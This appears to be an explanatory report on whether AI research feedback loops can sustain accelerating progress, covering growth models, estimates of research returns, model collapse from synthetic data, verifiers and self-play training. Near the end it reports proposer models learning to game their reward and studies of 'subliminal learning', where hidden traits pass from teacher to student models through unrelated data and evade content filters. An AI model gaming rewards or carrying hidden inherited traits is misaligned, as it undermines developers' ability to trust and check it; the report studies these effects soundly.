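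Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years. They think this delay might be reduced, and want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. How quickly AI produces benefits would then depend partly on reforms that no AI company controls.

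This argument hardly applies to the loops inside an AI company, which can use its own tools without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Slow customers could still hold the loops back indirectly, since their payments help fund the next model. But AI companies might bypass slow customers by entering industries themselves and running the whole business, which Reed suggests may be their best option.

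Kapoor and colleagues also raise a doubt about the research loop. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks that are easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. AI's successes in mathematics don't contradict this, because a proof is easy to verify. But the trial covered one generation of agents, and the team plans to repeat it regularly with newer ones.

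### Too little evidence for confidence

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a software explosion will happen for a more general reason: he thinks the available evidence is too weak to make one likely. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, he described such an explosion as ten years of progress in about six months, with fixed supplies of chips and outside data. He gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo's estimate is higher, mainly because he thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research in 2027 and expects progress to accelerate once it does.

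Someone can find each part of the scenario believable and still think the whole is unlikely. Eth and Davidson's argument has four unproven steps. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%. The figure would be higher if the steps were linked, and they probably are, because if AI can take over every research task, many copies of it are also more likely to do good research. Nobody has yet run an AI company without human researchers, so direct evidence of acceleration would be missing whether or not it is coming.

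Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either is high enough for the world to need a plan. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the question should dominate debates about AI safety. In an introduction to Naam's post, he predicted that AI in 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

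### The points in dispute

The disagreements come down to five inputs to the loops.

| Disputed point | Why growth might fade | Best reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Most jobs leave no record that a model could practise on | New learning methods often work far beyond the task they were made for | Whether models can learn unfamiliar work quickly on the job |
| Code | Faster coding moves the bottleneck to other steps | METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI | Whether the pace keeps rising after the first speed-up |
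| Number of agents | Copies of one model repeat each other's ideas | Anthropic's swarm far outperformed two researchers on one problem | Whether many agents can solve problems that one agent cannot |
| Checking | Automatic graders accept work that people would reject | AI research has some measures that are hard to fake | Whether high scores still mean useful models once AI optimizes for them |
| Physical inputs | Each further gain takes more chips and larger experiments | Better software reduces the computing that an experiment needs | How well small experiments predict the results of large ones |

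## How strong a feedback loop must be to sustain itself

These disputes are about what might weaken a loop, but a somewhat weaker loop can still keep growth accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong it has to be to do so. METR, where the lead author works, says in a note on the paper that it needs to know whether to expect an acceleration so that it can forecast what AI will be able to do (METR, 2026).

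### The growth equation

The paper starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labor. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. One measure of it is the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

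The exponent λ (lambda), which Davidson and Houlden call p, describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as the field advances. If β is 1 and the number of researchers never changes, A rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles. If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% with each doubling.

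Economists describe the same relationship as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in an input causes. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of the rate of improvement to efficiency is 1−β. For growth to speed up with a fixed number of researchers, this elasticity would have to exceed one, meaning each idea would have to make the next one easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from farming to semiconductors that found it to be well below one. Those industries kept growing steadily only by putting in more and more research.

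### Multiplying the links

AI adds a second way for efficiency gains to affect later improvements. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and the model does some of the research. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes the model 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises the rate of improvement by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities, 0.6, so halving any one of them halves the strength.

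Cunningham and colleagues add the loop's strength to the direct effect, 1−β, and compare the total with one, holding outside inputs such as people and chips fixed. If the total is below one, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up improvement by less than 1%, so the percentage growth rate falls. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is above one, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. For the loop of strength 0.6, the total would be 0.6 if β were 1, and growth would fade. If β were 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

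The condition can also take a form that AI companies could, at least in principle, check against their own data:

r × (% more research effort from 1% more capability) × (% more capability from 1% more efficiency) > 1

Here r is λ/β, the returns to research in Eth and Davidson's argument. It appears here because it measures how much a given amount of extra effort eventually raises efficiency.

### When AI does all the research

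The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so research effort is proportional to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by a research group that studies trends in AI, substitutes this into Jones's equation. The percentage growth rate becomes proportional to

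A^(λ−β)

It rises with A if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above one.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this is a model of a labor explosion, since the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer. An AI company could also work on making them cleverer and would presumably choose whichever approach helped more, so the model may understate how fast progress could be.

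Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden give the same formula in different symbols. With β set to 1, this factor is 2^(1−r). At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, and at r = 1.2 it takes about 13% less time, a difference that soon becomes large. In the table, the first doubling takes one year, and ten doublings make AI research about a thousand times as efficient.

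| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 years | 2.3 years | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.57 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but how sharply it does so depends on λ and β separately. Setting β to 1 makes λ equal to r, so an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2. That is unusual, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, compared with 3% at the median values in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where λ is 0.3.

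### Where steady exponential growth comes from

A closed loop, which gets no extra inputs from outside, is exactly exponential only if r equals one. Economists call this a knife edge, because any other value eventually makes growth speed up or fade. If r is close to one, though, the change could take a long time to notice. At r = 0.99 in the example above, after efficiency had risen a millionfold, a doubling would take only 15% longer than it did at the start.

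Steady exponential progress usually happens because people keep increasing the inputs. If research effort doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles r times a year, whether r is high or low. AI's record fits this explanation well. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each year, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold, the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. This kind of exponential progress needs no feedback from AI, and it would slow down if the inputs stopped growing.

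A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make this growth faster. Extra efficiency adds to research effort, which produces more efficiency, and so on, with a smaller gain each time around. A loop of constant strength k eventually multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1−k), the same formula as for the chain of work that dies out. A strength of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, and 0.8 multiplies it by five. The faster growth is still exponential and still depends on the outside inputs. So a loop below the threshold could explain the doubled pace at Anthropic that Salvaggio reports.

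### Fifteen percent and nine percent

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures capability by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Across past models, a 1% increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. One extra point therefore takes an efficiency gain of about 15%. They set r at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. This means research effort must rise by the same percentage as efficiency to keep the growth rate constant. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

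Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

No one has measured that directly, so the paper estimates an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since put the gain at about fourfold. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

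On these numbers, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, which is close enough to the threshold that the assumptions matter a great deal. For example, the value of r depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes if research inputs still triple every year.

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
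|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training, the paper's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026 would put the threshold below 9% and reverse the conclusion. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving that fast, r is below one.

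The 9% gain per point is also an average, and the true figure has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%. Measuring the gain from one model to the next would be much more informative than an average since 2025.

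The calibration also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. But there is evidence that recent algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. With a fixed supply of chips, new algorithms might raise capability by less than the calibration assumes. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger, though, and might look for other kinds if their chips were limited.

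### Why Naam finds a bigger gap

Naam uses the same model but thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, while the gap between 9% and 15% is less than a factor of two. Different assumptions about how much AI helps could explain the whole difference. Cunningham and colleagues say a fourfold gain is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity, because research needs chips as well as people.

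Both corrections are large. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is a gain of 3% per point, about a fifth of the threshold. If researchers are only twice as productive, the gain is about 1.5% per point, or a tenth of the threshold. These two results span almost exactly Naam's range.

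The correction for chips seems right in principle, so 9% is better read as an upper estimate of the average since early 2025. But a third may be the wrong share for labor now that AI does so much of the work. Both Naam's gap and the smaller one could also shrink quickly if newer models help more than older ones did, so neither figure is a forecast.

### Estimates of r

The calibration's r comes from a few years of data on language models, but other kinds of software have longer records. Ege Erdil, who doubts that a software explosion is likely, estimated r for several of them with Besiroglu and Ho in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). On a path of steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

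Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds, and the study converted those points into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. The study measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes, and estimated r at 0.83. The other software estimates in the table measure effort by the number of people publishing on each subject.

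| Area | What became more efficient | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing power for a given strength of play | 0.83 (90% range about 0.6 to 1.1) |
| Computer vision | Computing power for training | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice needed to learn a task | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | Running time | 1.28 to 6.90 |
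| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits | Running time | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| The whole US economy | Output for given amounts of labor and capital | 0.25 or 0.32, in two studies |

The four ranges without a central figure are 90% intervals, and only the SAT solver range is entirely above one. They are wide because each is based on a single data point, an average rate of progress over several years. The central estimates for all four are above one, but Epoch AI gives more weight to chess, where the data are much better. It concludes that an r above one is very plausible for software but not strongly supported by evidence. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25 for software.

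More data would not remove all the uncertainty, because it is often unclear what to count as research. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every year. Counting only the people working on that program, whose number quadruples each year, gives an estimated r of 0.5, while counting everyone in the wider field, whose number grows by 41% a year, gives 2. The problem is especially serious in new fields, where a small group can grow very fast. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

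Even a precise estimate of r would not necessarily answer the question about AI. The threshold of one applies when efficiency means how much computing it takes to run AI researchers, but the figures for computer vision measure the computing needed for training, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much practice a program needs. Eth and Davidson also concede that r could be lower once the supply of chips is fixed. It is unclear how far extra labor can make up for scarce chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

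These estimates don't prove that the feedback loop in software research must die out, although the figures for the whole economy might suggest that. They also don't justify treating an explosion as the default once AI does all the research.

### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

The single number used for capability so far does not distinguish the narrow abilities that the research loop needs from the broad ones that matter to the economy. For both to accelerate, better algorithms have to keep improving the broad abilities at close to the same rate as the narrow ones.

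Cunningham and colleagues express this by adding a term to the condition, the percentage change in the effect of algorithms on broad abilities when efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose the research loop has a total strength of 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the effect on broad abilities by 0.3%, the total for broad abilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so growth in those abilities still slows.

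They think this is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, while a shortage of data may hold back other skills. The gap might not last, because an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples or keep learning on the job. Either would quickly make it more useful at other tasks.

Acceleration can also be temporary, because Amdahl's law applies to costs as well as to time. A training run might cost $100 million, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the total falls to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to $50.5 million. A 1% cut in the cost of AI's half initially reduces the total by about 0.5%, but after these two rounds it reduces the total by only about 0.01%. The loop has then lost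 nearly all of its strength, even though AI hasn't become any worse at the work.

Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It could resume if AI learned to improve the other half. A spurt can also end because the thing AI is improving has little room to improve. If the programs that run a model's calculations use 50% of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as they are when the goal is to run an existing model faster. A company could therefore speed up for a year or two and then return to its earlier pace.

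### A second loop through cheaper agents

AI can also make itself cheaper to run, which lets a company run more agents on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop whose strength adds to that of the main one. A system whose main loop has a strength of 0.6 could therefore sustain itself if this second loop added the remaining 0.4.

So far, AI agents probably don't create a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people compete publicly. It estimated from interviews with contributors that human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, so running more agents would have added little. This was one task and one kind of agent, and better agents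 might level off later. Revenue also creates a feedback loop by paying for more chips, but that loop is slower and the calibration doesn't include it.

### Delays and losses

An improvement has no effect on research until someone has tested it, built it into a new model and put that model to work, and many ideas never get that far. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds both the delay and the loss to the model. The result is a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

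R = (share of the gain that survives × strength of the feedback) / rate at which research gets harder

As with k in the chain of work, effects grow from round to round only if R is above one.

If AI does all the research and no gains are lost, R equals the r from the earlier test. Losses lower R in proportion. With an r of 1.2, losing a fifth of the gains to failed tests and slow adoption would bring R down to 0.96. Burtsev notes that a system in which people review AI's ideas efficiently could lose very little, while a fully automated one could lose a lot if its ideas often failed.

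In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change R, because researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly even with R below one. R can also rise above one without anyone noticing, because small advantages grow slowly when R is just above one. The time an improvement takes to feed back into research also limits how fast an advantage can grow. If that takes six months and R is 1.5, an advantage can grow by at most half every six months, however much the company spends.

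In Burtsev's main scenarios, R falls below one as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, much as r does in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. A new approach to AI could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration. The scenarios differ only in the strength of the feedback. They all place artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is competent across a broad range of tasks, halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

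| Feedback | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The dates themselves mean little, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of growth and set the first row to match surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050. The differences between rows are more informative. Weak feedback never comes close to the threshold, yet it brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Moderate feedback exceeds the threshold only briefly and slightly, but still roughly halves the time to AGI. In this model, the strength of the feedback over the whole period matters more than whether it crosses the threshold.

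Companies also learn from each other, so an industry can pass the threshold even if none of its members would alone. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1. In Burtsev's scenarios, a group of developers that share ideas freely reaches superintelligence in 12.6 years, compared with 16.5 for more secretive laboratories, even though the group puts 20% less effort into research. Those numbers are invented too, but the effect they illustrate is missing from the calibration at Anthropic, which measures how much Claude helps Anthropic's own researchers and leaves out what the company and its competitors learn from each other.

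## Whether AI-generated training data improves or degrades later models

Companies learn from one another partly through text, because each new model trains on some of what earlier models wrote. A few years ago, many researchers expected this data loop to cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output. Collapse does happen under some conditions, but avoiding it isn't enough for growth. The loop can only make models better if each round adds something the previous model could not already produce reliably.

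### How a copy of a copy loses detail

The main cause of collapse is sampling error. A model's output is a finite sample of what it could write, so it leaves some things out by chance. The next model never sees them and is unlikely to produce them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, name two further causes. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, or the training procedure may miss the best fit. These errors build up over generations of models. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

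Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens in a very simple language model that learns only how often each word occurs. The table uses their formula to show the chance that a word is still in use if every generation writes as much text as the original contained and the next generation learns from that text alone.

| Times the word appeared in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
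|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Common words remain for very many rounds. But even a huge collection of text contains facts and phrases that appear only once or twice, and more than a third of those that appear once are lost after a single round.

Variety shrinks in a similar way. Suppose someone draws n numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws n numbers from the new curve, and so on. The numbers in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted curve tends to come out slightly too narrow. On average, each round multiplies the variance, a measure of how spread out the curve is, by

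1 − 1/n

If n is 100, an average of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. If n is 10,000, 99% remains. A typical run keeps less than the average, only about 13% at n = 100, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up.

Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. The average variance over many runs then stays constant. But Suresh and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance in a single run shrinks to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to n. Since real training sets are huge, they conclude that this kind of collapse could be very slow.

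### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, continued in the same way for nine generations, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

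When each generation of models trained on the previous generation's output and none of the original data, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The models often repeated themselves, but penalizing repetition made later generations even worse. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

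The experiment shows that collapse can happen within a few generations, but its conditions made collapse more likely. The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which leaves out unusual ones from the start. More importantly, no AI company discards its human-written text each time it trains a new model.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old training data with AI-generated data and keeping the old data while adding the new. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated these stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. When this replaced the old data, error rose with each generation of models.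 When it was added to the old data, error stayed level or fell slightly, perhaps because the growing dataset also gave later models more training.

They explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from T real data points with d inputs each, and the numbers it has to predict contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected error is

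E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Each later model learns from T new points that the previous model has labeled, with fresh noise of the same size. If the new points replace the old ones, the error after n rounds is n × E. If they join the old ones, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6 × E, or about 1.64 times the error of the first model. This is because the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the result by 1/i as much, and squaring that gives 1/i². With ten inputs, 111 points per round and a noise variance of 1, E is 0.1.

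| Training data after the first round | Error after 100 rounds | Multiple of the first model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 |
| Only synthetic data from the newest model, but one batch more each round | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 0.16 | 1.6 |

In the middle row, more data makes the error grow much more slowly than in the first row, but the error still has no upper limit.

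The proof of this bound assumes that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread out, each round has at least d + 2 points, and every round uses the same inputs. *Context Collapse* (2026) drops the last assumption and shows that the error still has a limit when each round brings new inputs. But neither proof covers neural networks, where the evidence is less clear. When Gerstgrasser's team trained image models on photographs of faces, adding data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The later models still drew recognizable men and women but no longer gave them details such as glasses.

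Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they define model collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, for example, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that adding data avoids collapse.

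Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the popular fear that future models will be useless is unrealistic, but that models will lose some rare cases. That seems right, although Schaeffer also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser's team and so is not neutral. The proportion of human-written text on the internet is falling, and nobody knows whether it will approach zero. If it does, the damage would appear first in rare cases and would hardly change the average error rate.

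Training only on synthetic data can also be safe if the data comes from a good source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. Under its mathematical assumptions, a model collapses only if errors can reach it, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source of information. This fits the results of the Pleias team, whose models did well after training on synthetic text based on Wikipedia, though the team ran only one cycle of generating data and training on it.

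However, keeping the old data only limits the damage. In the regression example, every later model is worse than the first. A loop in which models simply learn from samples of earlier models' output does not make later models better, no matter how many tokens it produces.

### What a verifier adds

AI-generated data can improve later models if a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, can tell good output from bad. Developers have a model write many answers, keep those that pass and train the next model on them. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct solution. A perfect verifier would keep only the correct solutions, so the next model would learn from answers far better than its predecessor usually gives. The verifier adds information by selecting among the answers, even though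 the model wrote them all.

Harder problems need a more accurate verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, only about 17% are, because nearly all the answers being checked are wrong. A small error rate therefore does the most damage on hard problems, which are the ones the model has most to learn from.

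A verifier can also be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organizations that have little data of their own and judge synthetic data by how well it matches that data. A perfect verifier could keep repeated training stable, but these organizations reject good examples of anything missing from their own data, so selection speeds up the loss of variety it is meant to prevent.

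Even without a verifier, a model can surpass its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose a teacher answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If it answers 25 times and its mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time, so a student trained on majority answers can be more accurate than a single answer from the teacher. But if the teacher gets a question right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right only about 15% of the time, and the student learns to give the wrong answer more often than the teacher does. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reviews mathematical work showing that a model trained on another model's predictions can outperform it under suitable conditions.

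The gain from voting is also limited. Once a student gives the majority answer every time, another vote changes nothing. AlphaZero could keep improving for much longer because it learned from the results of games.

### Models that set their own tasks

A verifier is of little use without problems, and people can write only so many. Since 2025, researchers have had models write the problems too. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees two of these three and has to work out the third. The computer checks the answer, so the check does not depend on the model's own judgment.

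The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. For other tasks, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, which is highest for tasks that are hard but possible. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks. Before a task enters training, the computer checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky operations and gives the same output when run twice.

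The researchers trained several small models this way, starting from a single trivial program. They then tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems not used in training.

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
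| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Most of its gain was in mathematics, although its practice problems all involved code. This supports Patel's argument that methods invented for one task often help with others.

The smallest model's scores on tasks like those it practised levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger Qwen models kept improving. The team sees this as a sign that better models gain more from self-play. If so, the loop could in principle speed up as it went on. However, the two larger models began with almost the same score, so the 14-billion-parameter model probably benefited from its size, which self-play doesn't increase.

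Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried a version without a computer to check the answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers them. The Challenger earns a reward when the Solver is unsure. Huang and colleagues report that, over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 3.8 points on tests of general reasoning and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model gained 3.7. That is only about 1.2 or 1.3 points per round, and three rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue or fade.

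Longer runs have tended to stall or break down. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a recent study that attributes the stalling to proposers that learn to game their reward instead of writing useful problems. More fundamentally, the paper adds, once the tasks have nothing left to teach the solver, further training only makes it more likely to give the answers it already favored.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) looked for the cause of the breakdowns by having models predict the output of short programs. When the researchers removed the filter that decides which tasks enter training, the models collapsed and did not recover, whatever the reward. The same happened in a tiny artificial programming language, which rules out quirks of Python. Letting the proposer check the true answers while the solver relied on its own judgment made the collapse come sooner. *Recursive Self-Improvement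 in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that collapse is the normal result when either the filter on tasks or the link between reward and reality fails.

Newer systems therefore use more outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to the R-Zero loop and trains only on tasks of medium difficulty. SPICE takes its questions and reference answers from documents, according to *Learning What to Practice* (2026). The agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) write their own questions but rely on a search engine to improve. These changes make the loops more stable but less self-contained.

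*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to pretraining, the stage in which a model normally learns from vast amounts of human text. One model searched for computer programs whose output was useful for another model to learn from, and neither was trained on any natural data. The second model still got steadily better at predicting several kinds of natural data, and its improvement followed a predictable curve as computing power increased.

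If this works at a large scale, a shortage of human text would no longer limit training. Cowsik and colleagues describe the supply of data as effectively unbounded and limited only by computing, which would make computing the scarce input. But a model still can't learn a historical date or a customer's preferences from abstract programs.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

AI-generated training data can pass on a model's traits even when the data doesn't mention them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a student model on the numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes picked up the obsession and answered questions about its favorite animal with phrases such as "Purrfect!" Researchers call this subliminal learning. It occurred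 reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and later studies found it in smaller models with public weights.

A student model sometimes inherits a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models a preference for one of 30 colors and found that their students often came to prefer the same color or a related one.

A filter that reads the data would not help, because the numbers contain nothing about cats. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found signs that the trait travels through patterns in the models' weights that are unrelated to meaning. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. They also found that the transfer might be detectable,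 because the changes the data would make to a student's weights correlate with the direction in which they had pushed the teacher.

It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If so, companies could avoid the effect by training all the weights. But OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check the argument on the models where the effect was most reliable.

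For a feedback loop, it matters more whether such traits grow stronger from one generation to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits through a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output. In most runs, the traits faded or held steady. In the few where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which would probably alert its developers. A hidden trait therefore seems unlikely to keep growing, but one that holds steady could stay in a company's models for many generations. A verifier that only checks whether answers are correct would not filter it out.

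### Which data loops can compound

A data loop has a k, as the chain of work does. Here, k is the improvement in one round divided by the improvement in the round before. How k changes depends largely on where the new information comes from.

| How the data is made | Source of new information | Likely course of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the last model | None | None, and collapse if the data replaces the original |
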